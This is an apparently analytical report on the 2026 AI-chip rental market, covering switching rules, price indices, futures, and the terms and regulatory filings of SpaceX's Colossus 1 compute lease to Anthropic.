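The European Union has gone further by limiting switching charges by law. Since January 2024, its Data Act has barred providers from charging departing customers more than the cost of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Since September 2025, providers have also been barred from charging more than their costs for transfers between clouds that a customer uses in parallel. AWS has published the data formats of its more than 200 services to comply with the Act.

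A second law, the Digital Markets Act, places extra duties on very large companies that it classes as "gatekeepers". The European Commission had been examining whether AWS and Microsoft should have this status for their cloud services. In December 2026 it ordered both to bring those services into line with the Act, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*. The Commission objected that proprietary technical features lock customers in, a larger obstacle to switching than transfer fees.

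These measures make it cheaper to move work, but none of them cancels a minimum payment that a customer has already promised.

### Spending obligations in AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) directly examined AI developers' commitments. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers, and the agreements required the developers to spend a large part of that money on the investor's cloud.

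The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to change provider, for both contractual and technical reasons. The partnerships could also limit other companies' access to computing capacity and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The report described possible effects and did not find that any company had broken the law. It appeared in the last days of the Biden administration, and its influence on later enforcement is uncertain.

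Since then, both developers have added suppliers, so the partnerships did not tie either to a single cloud. But adding a supplier while demand is growing is much easier than leaving one. Each new contract gives the developer another place to run its models and usually commits it to another minimum payment.

### What applies to AI chips

Most of the barriers to switching in the British inquiry are weaker for a frontier developer than for a bank or a supermarket. Training and running models requires little of the Microsoft software that the CMA examined. Anthropic already divides its work among several clouds and types of chip, although moving work to a new type of chip takes engineering effort. Transfer fees are also tiny compared with the cost of the chips. At $0.04 per gigabyte, moving 100 petabytes, a thousand times the data in the earlier example, would cost $4 million, less than 0.1%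 of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

The CMA's finding that spending commitments do not harm competition is weak evidence about commitments as large as Anthropic's to Amazon. Anthropic's contract runs for ten years, longer than any AWS agreement in the CMA's data, and commits it to spend at least $110 billion, about eight times what all British customers spent on cloud services in 2024. The CMA also looked only at whether rival clouds could compete and did not consider whether a customer could afford to stop using the service.

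How easily other businesses could take over a developer's capacity depends largely on who owns the chips. If Anthropic gave capacity back to AWS, existing AWS customers could rent it without changing cloud, so the low switching rate would hardly matter. If a neocloud owned the chips, most new users would have to add a second provider. The largest customers often use more than one already, but very few small customers do. Adding a provider for a single AI project is still much easier than moving a whole company's systems, so the 1% figure probably understates how many customers would be willing to add one.

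The CMA's findings on AI also suggest that there may be few ready buyers. In 2025 it reported that only a few customers rented AI chips through the cloud and that most of them were AI developers. That evidence is more than a year old, and it excludes companies such as Meta that run AI on their own chips. The number of customers is small partly because many ordinary businesses pay for access to a finished model and leave the choice of chips to the company that runs it. Their demand could help fill a departing developer's data centres, but the company renting the chips to serve them might well be a rival developer.

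## The rental market for AI chips in the 2026 shortage

In early 2026, smaller companies wanted to rent more AI chips than they could find. If a developer had released a large block of compute then, these companies would probably have taken much of it for inference and for training modest models. Hardly any could have trained a frontier model on it, because that takes tens of thousands of closely linked chips controlled by one company. By November, rents for the newest chips were falling, and some start-ups were soon trying to sublet capacity they no longer needed.

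### Who rents chips, and for how long

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market by contract length. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rentals, so it hears about unpublished deals.

Capacity rented hourly, on the spot market or for under three months is mostly left over from longer deals, though a few providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in these short rentals. Start-ups and smaller AI developers usually sign for one to three years. Frontier developers dominate contracts of four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The market is therefore fragmented, with many buyers and sellers, mainly for contracts of up to three years.

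Neoclouds supply much of the rental market, but they generally prefer long contracts with large customers because one big deal takes less selling than dozens of small ones. Most banks also want a tenant or guarantor with a strong credit rating, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's cluster and passes the compute on to an AI developer, so even a small neocloud's chips may be used by a frontier developer.

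Some customers also resell time they have reserved. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. In December, brokers described start-ups quietly renting out spare servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. These deals are hard to follow from outside, and Tunguz complains that buyers cannot tell which start-up has bought too much and is selling at a discount.

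In July, the compute broker Compute Exchange opened a separate market for buying and selling used AI chips (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). A supplier that owns unwanted chips could sell them there, but a developer that only rents its chips has none to sell.

### Why nobody knows the size of the fragmented market

There is no good estimate of the size of the AI chip rental market. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* values all AI compute at $360 billion in 2025 but doesn't separate short contracts from the total. Most rental deals are private, and a count could include the same chip two or three times if one company rents it to another that rents it out again.

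Ownership figures give a rough upper limit on the neoclouds' part of the fragmented market. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers and Chinese companies owned about 76% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which leaves about 4.8 million H100e. SpaceX's AI developers used about 0.6 million of that. The other 4.2 million include chips that governments and businesses keep for themselves and neocloud chips on five-year contracts, so the neoclouds' part must be well below 4.2 million. The fragmented market also includes an unknown number of chips that the hyperscalers rent out on short terms.

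### The price of an H100

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The composite index is an average weighted toward hyperscalers, and the ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index ($ per hour) | On demand ($ per hour) | One-year contract ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
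| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

H100 rents fell for two years as suppliers installed more chips. Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, called this the bursting of a rental bubble. The price of a one-year contract then rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people had expected rents to fall further when Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived. From January to March, the rise was 32%, close to the roughly 30% that Epoch AI gave in May.

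The composite index fell slightly over the same months. Providers seldom change their posted hourly prices, so the first sign of a shortage is that no chips are available to rent. Even in April, a one-year contract cost about a fifth less than in early 2023, so buyers who looked only at the price could have missed the shortage.

Prices still varied widely later in the year. In July, an H100 cost from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. AWS was then charging $5.97 for its short prepaid reservations, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). That was 15% more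 than in August.

### Rents in autumn 2026

Rental prices for newer chips rose sharply and then partly fell back. Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals, measured a 40% rise in the hourly price of a B200, from $6.38 to $8.92 over the three months to early December. SemiAnalysis measured a 20% rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Both sets of figures come from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

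Contract rents for the B300 and GB300, by contrast, fell 10% in November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis' data. New supply was the main reason:

- Nvidia and several smaller cloud companies were preparing more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental.
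- New US export rules had left about 300 megawatts without its former overseas customers.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that there were now two markets. Blocks of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, he said, while some tightly linked clusters were getting much more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk has reason to play down a fall in prices because he sells compute. But SpaceX did cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which Parekh notes is about what Anthropic and Google already paid. Before the cut, small renters had been paying at least a quarter more than the largest ones.

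SpaceX was also advertising about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on them. The asking price of about $5 an hour was 23% below the market rate. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this block was probably no more than 3% of Anthropic's compute. A much larger block might need a bigger discount, although SpaceX had its own reason to rent these chips out quickly, because many new ones were due in 2027.

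The head of the neocloud General Compute estimated that the export rules might return a total of about one gigawatt to the market, and thought this too little to cause a severe glut. If that judgement is right, the market could, at least while demand is growing, absorb much of the capacity of a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which was using about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But this is the opinion of one seller, who would not gain by predicting a glut.

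### Futures

A company that expects to need chips later can try to protect itself against rising rents. In August, the derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced plans to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Each contract would cover 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and buyers could trade up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

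Suppose a start-up will need 100 H100s for a month next year. It buys 100 contracts at $2.70 an hour. If the index is at $3.20 when the contracts expire, the start-up receives $0.50 for each of 73,000 chip-hours, or $36,500, which roughly covers the increase in its rent. The contracts settle in cash, however, and in March 2026 the start-up would have found no chips to rent with the money.

A deep futures market could also help a supplier that took back a developer's cluster. The supplier could fix part of its income in advance and rent the chips to many small customers on short terms, so it would depend less on one customer with a five-year contract.

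### Did OpenAI and Anthropic cause the shortage?

Epoch AI called the two developers "the most likely culprits" for the tight supply and the 30% rise in rents. It based this on how fast they were growing and signing contracts, and didn't analyse the prices.

SemiAnalysis' evidence largely supports the claim. For most of 2026, nearly all new capacity was rented on long contracts, leaving little available for terms under three years. The big developers also rented on shorter terms to supplement their own clusters, and they renewed leases on old H100s and H200s that would otherwise have returned to the market. For example, if developers held 80 of every 100 chips and took five more, their supply would grow by about 6%, but everyone else's would shrink by a quarter.

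The timing fits less well, because several of the deals that Epoch AI lists, including Anthropic's April agreements with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, came after most of the rise in one-year rents. Older contracts could still have contributed to the rise, because they reserved chips that suppliers were installing that winter.

Other buyers also wanted more compute. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* attributes higher rents to companies running open-weight models on rented chips. Use of H100s and their price on Ornn's index both jumped after new releases. Open models' share of the volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had risen from 27% to 75%. SemiAnalysis also cites demand from image and video generators and newly funded AI start-ups.

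A sharp rise in memory prices also limited supply. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. This would have put upward pressure on rents even if neither developer had signed a contract.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand for chips was probably the largest single cause of the shortage. Their reservations mainly affected who went short, because anyone without a long contract had to compete for what was left. Both companies were rationing their own customers, so they probably left little of their reserved capacity idle. If they had rented by the hour instead, they would have needed about as many chips and would have bid up the hourly price.

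### Who went short

Small companies struggled to rent even a few machines. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked had sold out. Some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented single machines. CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*.

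The longer minimum term matters more to a small company than the higher price. At $2.35 an hour, 64 chips cost about $1.3 million for one year and $4.0 million for three. If the provider wants 25% in advance, the company must pay about $1 million up front for a three-year contract, instead of $330,000 for a one-year contract. The price-data company Silicon Data told SiliconANGLE (2026) that some buyers were so anxious to secure chips that they paid more than the current hourly rate for future capacity.

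Companies that rent chips to run models for others also earned less for each unit of work. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. For a company facing both changes, rent would nearly triple as a share of revenue unless each chip produced more tokens. Such companies might want a departing developer's chips but be unable to pay what the developer had paid.

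There is little evidence about universities in 2026 specifically. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or check claims about frontier models. The shortage probably made this worse, because a laboratory whose grant covers a few months of experiments can hardly sign a three-year contract.

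The shortage also affected the developers' own customers. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that OpenAI closed its video model Sora partly to free compute, and that Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 the previous November. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times, OpenAI promised to double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

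If a developer withdrew, many of these customers would probably turn to its rivals, which would then want the developer's chips to serve them. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, told Scientific American that even if OpenAI stopped developing good models, its compute would still give it "a ton of power."

### What lets one block of compute replace another

Two blocks with the same H100e can suit different work. Large models, for example, need a lot of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, which in practice means two eight-chip machines. According to SemiAnalysis, many large models run best on the GB300, which links 72 chips closely together, while the H100 can still be better value for training.

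Links between chips matter most in training. Each chip works on part of the job and must exchange results with the others at every step, so slow links delay them all. Nvidia sells the H100 in a version with fast direct links, called SXM, and a cheaper one that uses ordinary PCIe connections. According to GMI Cloud's *How much does it cost to rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs*, the SXM version is 30% to 40% faster for large training jobs, and PCIe clusters slow down badly beyond two to four chips on work that needs constant communication. GMI Cloud charges $2.40 an hour for SXM and $2.00 for PCIe, and considers PCIe good enough for most inference.

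Inference is easier to split across sites than training because each request is separate. A company can run independent copies of a model in Texas and Norway. The company does need enough chips for busy hours, whereas training runs day and night.

Software, location and contract terms can also rule out a swap. Code written for one maker's chips may need rewriting for another's. Some customers must keep data in a particular country, and US export rules bar Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in South East Asia. A buyer with three months of work can't use a five-year lease unless someone else will take over the rest of the term.

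### A cluster of 200,000 chips in 390 parcels

If a supplier took back a cluster of 200,000 H100s, it could offer about 390 parcels of 512 chips, each made up of 64 eight-chip machines. At $2.74 per chip-hour, each parcel would cost about $1.0 million a month.

If each chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit work, one parcel performs about 5.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the parcel could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens in that time.

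| Job | Could one parcel do it? |
|---|---|
| Run a trillion-parameter model for customers | Yes, about 32 copies at once |
| Adapt an existing small model to a company's data | Yes, usually with chips to spare |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens | Yes, in about a month |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | Yes, in about a year |
| Match a frontier run of 100,000 chips for three months | No, it would take about 49 years |

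A parcel is therefore enough for most of what small companies want to do, but finding enough of these companies would be harder. The supplier would need 390 customers able to pay about $12 million a year each, or a larger number sharing parcels, to bring in $4.8 billion. A rival developer could rent the whole cluster under one contract, and the supplier's lenders would probably prefer that.

The parcels are also divided only by contract. The chips stay in the same building on the same network, so a company that rented 195 parcels would again have about 100,000 linked chips. A supplier that wanted to keep the cluster out of frontier training would have to limit how much any one customer could rent. AWS's cap on short reservations, for example, equals four parcels per customer.

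### Amazon's and Google's own chips

Much of Anthropic's compute comes from chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, besides its Google TPUs, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at a campus in Indiana. Small buyers would find Trainium chips and TPUs harder to use than Nvidia's because most AI code is written for Nvidia's software, CUDA, while these chips have their own compilers and tools. Popular models and programming libraries often work on them, but a small company may have nobody who can fix the ones that don't.

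The open market for Trainium and TPUs also seems thin. SemiAnalysis tracks rents for nine Nvidia and AMD chips, but not for any version of Trainium or the TPU. A start-up renting H100s can easily switch neoclouds, but Trainium comes from Amazon and most TPU rentals come from Google.

Small companies could still use the chips indirectly if Amazon ran open-weight models on the Indiana campus and sold the output to thousands of them, since customers would not need to know which chip produced it. Demand would then be spread across many customers, but Amazon alone would control the capacity. Another frontier developer with experience of these chips could use them for training.

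### Training across separate sites

If developers could train as well on chips scattered across several sites as on one cluster, the size of each block would matter less. The obstacle is the amount of data the sites must exchange. A model with 10 billion parameters produces about 20 gigabytes of updates at two bytes per parameter, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips sit idle 94% of the time.

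In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before combining its results with the others'. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites in this example would wait only 3% of the time. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose further training used computers around the world. Most of these computers generated practice answers, which is inference and easy to split across machines. Microsoft took the opposite approach that year and connected its new data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated high-speed network so that they could work on the same training jobs. That suits a company with several very large sites, but does little for one that rents a few hundred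 chips from each of a dozen neoclouds.

A rival can run its models on scattered chips, which frees its own closely linked chips for training. Musk said SpaceX wanted to rent outside compute to run its Grok models so that it could use all the capacity it kept at its Colossus 2 site for training. He was interested only in GB300s that were already running. Suppose a developer uses 40,000 of its 100,000 closely linked chips for inference. If it moves that work to 78 rented parcels, it can train on all 100,000, two-thirds more than before.

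## Colossus 1: a developer rents its data centre to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX rented Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips drawing over 300 megawatts, and Anthropic expected to have access within the month. The deal is the closest real test of what happens when a frontier developer gives up a large working cluster. SpaceX found a customer very quickly and at a high price. But that customer was a direct rival, chips were scarce, and SpaceX kept far more compute for its own models than it rented out.

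### Why SpaceX had a data centre to spare

The company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses working as one cluster. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cited unnamed insiders who said the plan failed because delays on the links between the campuses, made worse by ageing network equipment, slowed the whole cluster. The other two campuses are more than ten miles from Colossus 1, but distance alone was probably not the main obstacle, since Microsoft connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for joint training over a network it built for the purpose.

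The chips were also badly matched. The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities estimated that Colossus 1 held about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* in Tom's Hardware. In training, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones at every step.

A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. If the work at Colossus 1 were split equally among its 220,000 chips, the faster ones would have to wait for the H100s. The cluster would then perform like 220,000 H100s, about 12% below its combined peak of about 251,000 H100 equivalents. Joining the site to Colossus 2, which SpaceX built around newer chips such as the GB200, would waste much more, because each GB200 there would run at about 40% of its peak speed. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving slower chips less work, but that takes effort.

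Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that xAI was getting 11% of its chips' theoretical output, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. The mix of chips can't explain most of that gap, since a 12% loss would only lower 40% to about 35%. If the 11% figure is right, slow networks, poor software or too little work for the chips must account for the rest.

Elon Musk gave a simpler explanation, writing that he was content to lease out Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer with a new site would move out of its most awkward one first. SpaceX could have used the old chips to run Grok for customers, but Grok may not have had enough users to need them all.

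SpaceX gave up only part of its compute. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the combined power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at about one gigawatt, so Colossus 1 accounted for roughly a third. SpaceX's own AI developers still had more compute than before the deal. Epoch AI estimates that they had 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, up from about 0.6 million at the end of 2025. They were training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 throughout this period.

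### How quickly Anthropic could use it

Anthropic announced the agreement on 6 May in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, promising that the chips would be available "within the month". The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers and stopped lowering them at busy times for its Pro and Max plans. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that a shortage of computing capacity had previously forced Anthropic to impose strict limits on developers.

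Anthropic credited the higher limits partly to its other recent compute deals, so they don't prove that Claude was running at Colossus 1 that day. The payment terms are better evidence, because SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the capacity, and the full fee from July. By then the agreement covered about 325,000 chips, because Anthropic was also adding GB200s at Colossus 2 during June. The handover therefore took about two months. Neither company has published how heavily Anthropic used the chips in that time.

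A new data centre of this size would have taken a year or more to build. Colossus 1 already had power, cooling and working chips. Anthropic had paying customers waiting and software that already ran on Nvidia hardware.

The site also suited Anthropic's plan to use the capacity mainly for inference, as reported in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The mix of chips that made Colossus 1 awkward for training mattered very little to Anthropic, because each inference request is separate and an old chip in one part of the building doesn't hold up a new one elsewhere.

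The deal may still have affected frontier training. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, so any customer work it moved to Colossus 1 freed chips elsewhere for research. If the new chips only met demand that Anthropic had been turning away, they helped its research indirectly, by bringing in revenue.

### The terms from May to November

Neither company has published the agreements themselves, so the terms come from the descriptions in their announcements and filings.

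| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | Capacity and payment | How the deal could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | Over 220,000 chips, no price | Not stated |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, less in May and June | 90 days' notice from either side, after three months |
| September | Anthropic's draft filing | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
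| 26 October | Anthropic's public filing | Up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery in December | 90 days' notice from either side, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The September figure comes from IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report on documents that Reuters had seen. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October terms.

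At the June rate, Anthropic paid an average of $5.27 per chip-hour. If the roughly 105,000 chips outside Colossus 1 were all GB200s, the whole block was equivalent to about 516,000 H100e and cost about $3.32 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 contracts cost less in March, at $2.00 to $2.70. Mirae Asset's analysts had expected Colossus 1 to earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, but at $3.32 it would earn about $7.3 billion. Although SpaceX had no very good use for the site, it got a high price because Anthropic and other buyers were short of chips.

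Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the deal's value over three years, while Musk called it a 180-day lease. Both descriptions fit the June terms. The agreement couldn't be ended for the first three months and then required 90 days' notice, so it was certain to last only about 180 days. Anthropic was therefore committed to paying at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. The rest depended on neither company ending the agreement.

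Under the terms filed in October, Anthropic's monthly payment will be almost two and a half times the June rate once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that Google was to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. At that price per chip, Anthropic's extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 more chips. This estimate is rough, because SpaceX may also have changed the price of the chips Anthropic already had.

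Most of the $120.5 billion is still uncertain. If the initial periods end on the last days of January and March and Anthropic gives notice immediately, it will be free of both agreements by the end of June 2027. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month, it would pay $21.7 billion from December until then, or 18% of the maximum.

The agreements' end date is also unclear. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Either the companies have extended the agreements beyond May 2029, or Anthropic doesn't expect to spend the full amount.

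Reports in November conflicted about the future of the contracts, and none gave new terms. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) relayed an account of a meeting between Anthropic executives and financial analysts, according to which the contracts would not continue past mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take all the compute back but that he expected the opposite, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reported. Ten days later he said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026).

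The first report is second-hand and the last comes from the seller, so neither is reliable. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity before any other, since it is expensive, easy to cancel and due for replacement by cheaper long-term capacity. But the replacements may not arrive in time. The first gigawatt of AMD chips, for example, is due in the first half of 2027, so Anthropic could be short of capacity again if it left SpaceX in the spring and AMD was late.

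### What the notice period does to each side

SpaceX asked for the short commitment. Musk said this was because he thought the company might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Most suppliers want long contracts because they borrow against them. SpaceX is also a developer, so it had a use for recovered chips that a neocloud would not have. A developer that had stopped training for good would not have this reason to keep the contract short.

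The same right exposes Anthropic to a sudden loss of capacity or a higher price. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer a new contract at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), his argument assumes that newly elected Democratic governors will slow the construction of data centres and withdraw their tax breaks. The incoming governor of Texas had campaigned for a pause in approving new ones.

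The threat is real, but Anthropic probably couldn't pay what Palihapitiya suggests. Twice the December rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than the $5.7 billion a month Anthropic earned from all its customers in the third quarter. At that price, Anthropic would have to keep only the most valuable part of the capacity and ration its customers' usage again. SpaceX would then need another buyer for the remaining chips.

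Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that share will rise to about 43% if Anthropic and Google pay their full rates and the rest of SpaceX's revenue stays level.

### What SpaceX told the regulator

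SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the deal, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing its documents. On 29 May SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements. Companies don't normally have to publish contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but they must publish any that the business is "substantially dependent" on.

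SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the company did not depend on these agreements. They argued that compute was so scarce that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the deal ended, and that SpaceX could also run its own models on them. They added that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty, which they considered incompatible with substantial dependence. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July, according to McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026) in *Post-mortem*.

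SpaceX had a clear interest in giving this answer. If it had conceded that Anthropic was hard to replace, it might have had to publish the agreements less than two weeks before its shares began trading. Investors would also have worried about a new line of business that relied on one customer. But misleading the SEC during a share sale carries serious legal risks, so SpaceX presumably had some grounds for its confidence. SpaceX also made clear that its answer depended on the shortage.

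Events in June suggested that SpaceX could find other customers for its computing capacity. Google had already agreed to rent 110,000 chips from it. News of a contract with Reflection AI, a smaller developer of open-weight models, followed on 22 June. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) put that contract at $150 million a month until the end of 2029. Both customers rented other capacity, so their contracts don't prove that anyone would have taken Colossus 1, with its old network and mixed chips, at the same price.

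A more direct test came in the autumn, when SpaceX had to find a new user for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was giving up. Mirae Asset had estimated that Colossus 1 contained the same number, so these chips are probably part of the original deal. SpaceX may find customers for them soon, but its discount of nearly a quarter on the market rate suggests that "easily" is optimistic for older chips, even while most of the market was still short of capacity.

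The letter's other argument has weakened. Either company could have given notice in August and left by early November under the June terms, but neither can give notice before January under the October terms. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX's later filings don't name Anthropic and mention only an initial period of "a number of months".

SpaceX would find it hardest to resell its capacity if several customers left together. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk says it wants more capacity. Both companies would be most likely to leave when they could get cheaper chips elsewhere, and other buyers could then get those chips too.

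### The right to take the compute back

The morning after Anthropic's announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". He did not define harm or say who would judge it. Willison, quoted by the blog Sensemaker, presumed that Musk himself would decide, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

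The published terms contain only the ordinary right to give notice. Several widely repeated statements about the deal come from Musk alone.

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| Either company may leave on 90 days' notice | Both companies' filings |
| Notice is possible only after periods ending in January and March 2027 | Anthropic's filing |
| SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity | Musk on X |
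| SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" | Musk on X |

Sensemaker reports that the condition is missing from a leaked text of the deal, but the text's existence is unconfirmed. The agreements could contain a clause that neither company has described. Musk may also have only been explaining when he would use the right to give notice.

The difference matters mainly before the initial periods end. Until then, SpaceX would probably breach the agreements if it took the chips back over a judgement about harm, unless a clause allowed this. Afterwards, SpaceX could give notice for any reason or none, including disapproval of Claude, a wish to use the chips for Grok or a higher offer from another customer, and Anthropic would have 90 days to move its work. A special clause would then help SpaceX only if it allowed a faster exit.

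The post alone is too little evidence for Sensemaker's view that it marks a turning point for the whole industry, or for its advice that developers assume every compute contract contains such a condition. A supplier that has promised capacity for ten years can't add a condition on social media. But the worry about SpaceX itself is reasonable, because it competes with Anthropic and Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed quickly. Earlier in 2026 he called the company's AI "misanthropic and evil", then approved the lease after meeting its staff.

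Musk softened the threat later in May. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" but repeated that SpaceX might need the compute if supply became very tight, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026). A shortage is the more likely reason for SpaceX to take the chips back, and the worst one for Anthropic, because other suppliers would then have little spare capacity.

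### How far the case applies to a withdrawal

Small companies were also looking for chips in May 2026, but SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 under a single contract. Renting out the site in parcels of 512 chips would have taken 430 contracts. SpaceX's later deals followed the same pattern. At their full rates, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI would together pay about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year. Anthropic would pay 74% of this, Google 22% and Reflection AI less than 4%. The annual total matches the income that Musk has told investors to expect from $35 billion of investment.

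Even Reflection AI is hardly a typical small buyer. Nvidia has invested $800 million in it, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) suggests that the extra capacity could help it compete with frontier developers. At Google's price per chip, Reflection's contract would cover about 18,000 chips.

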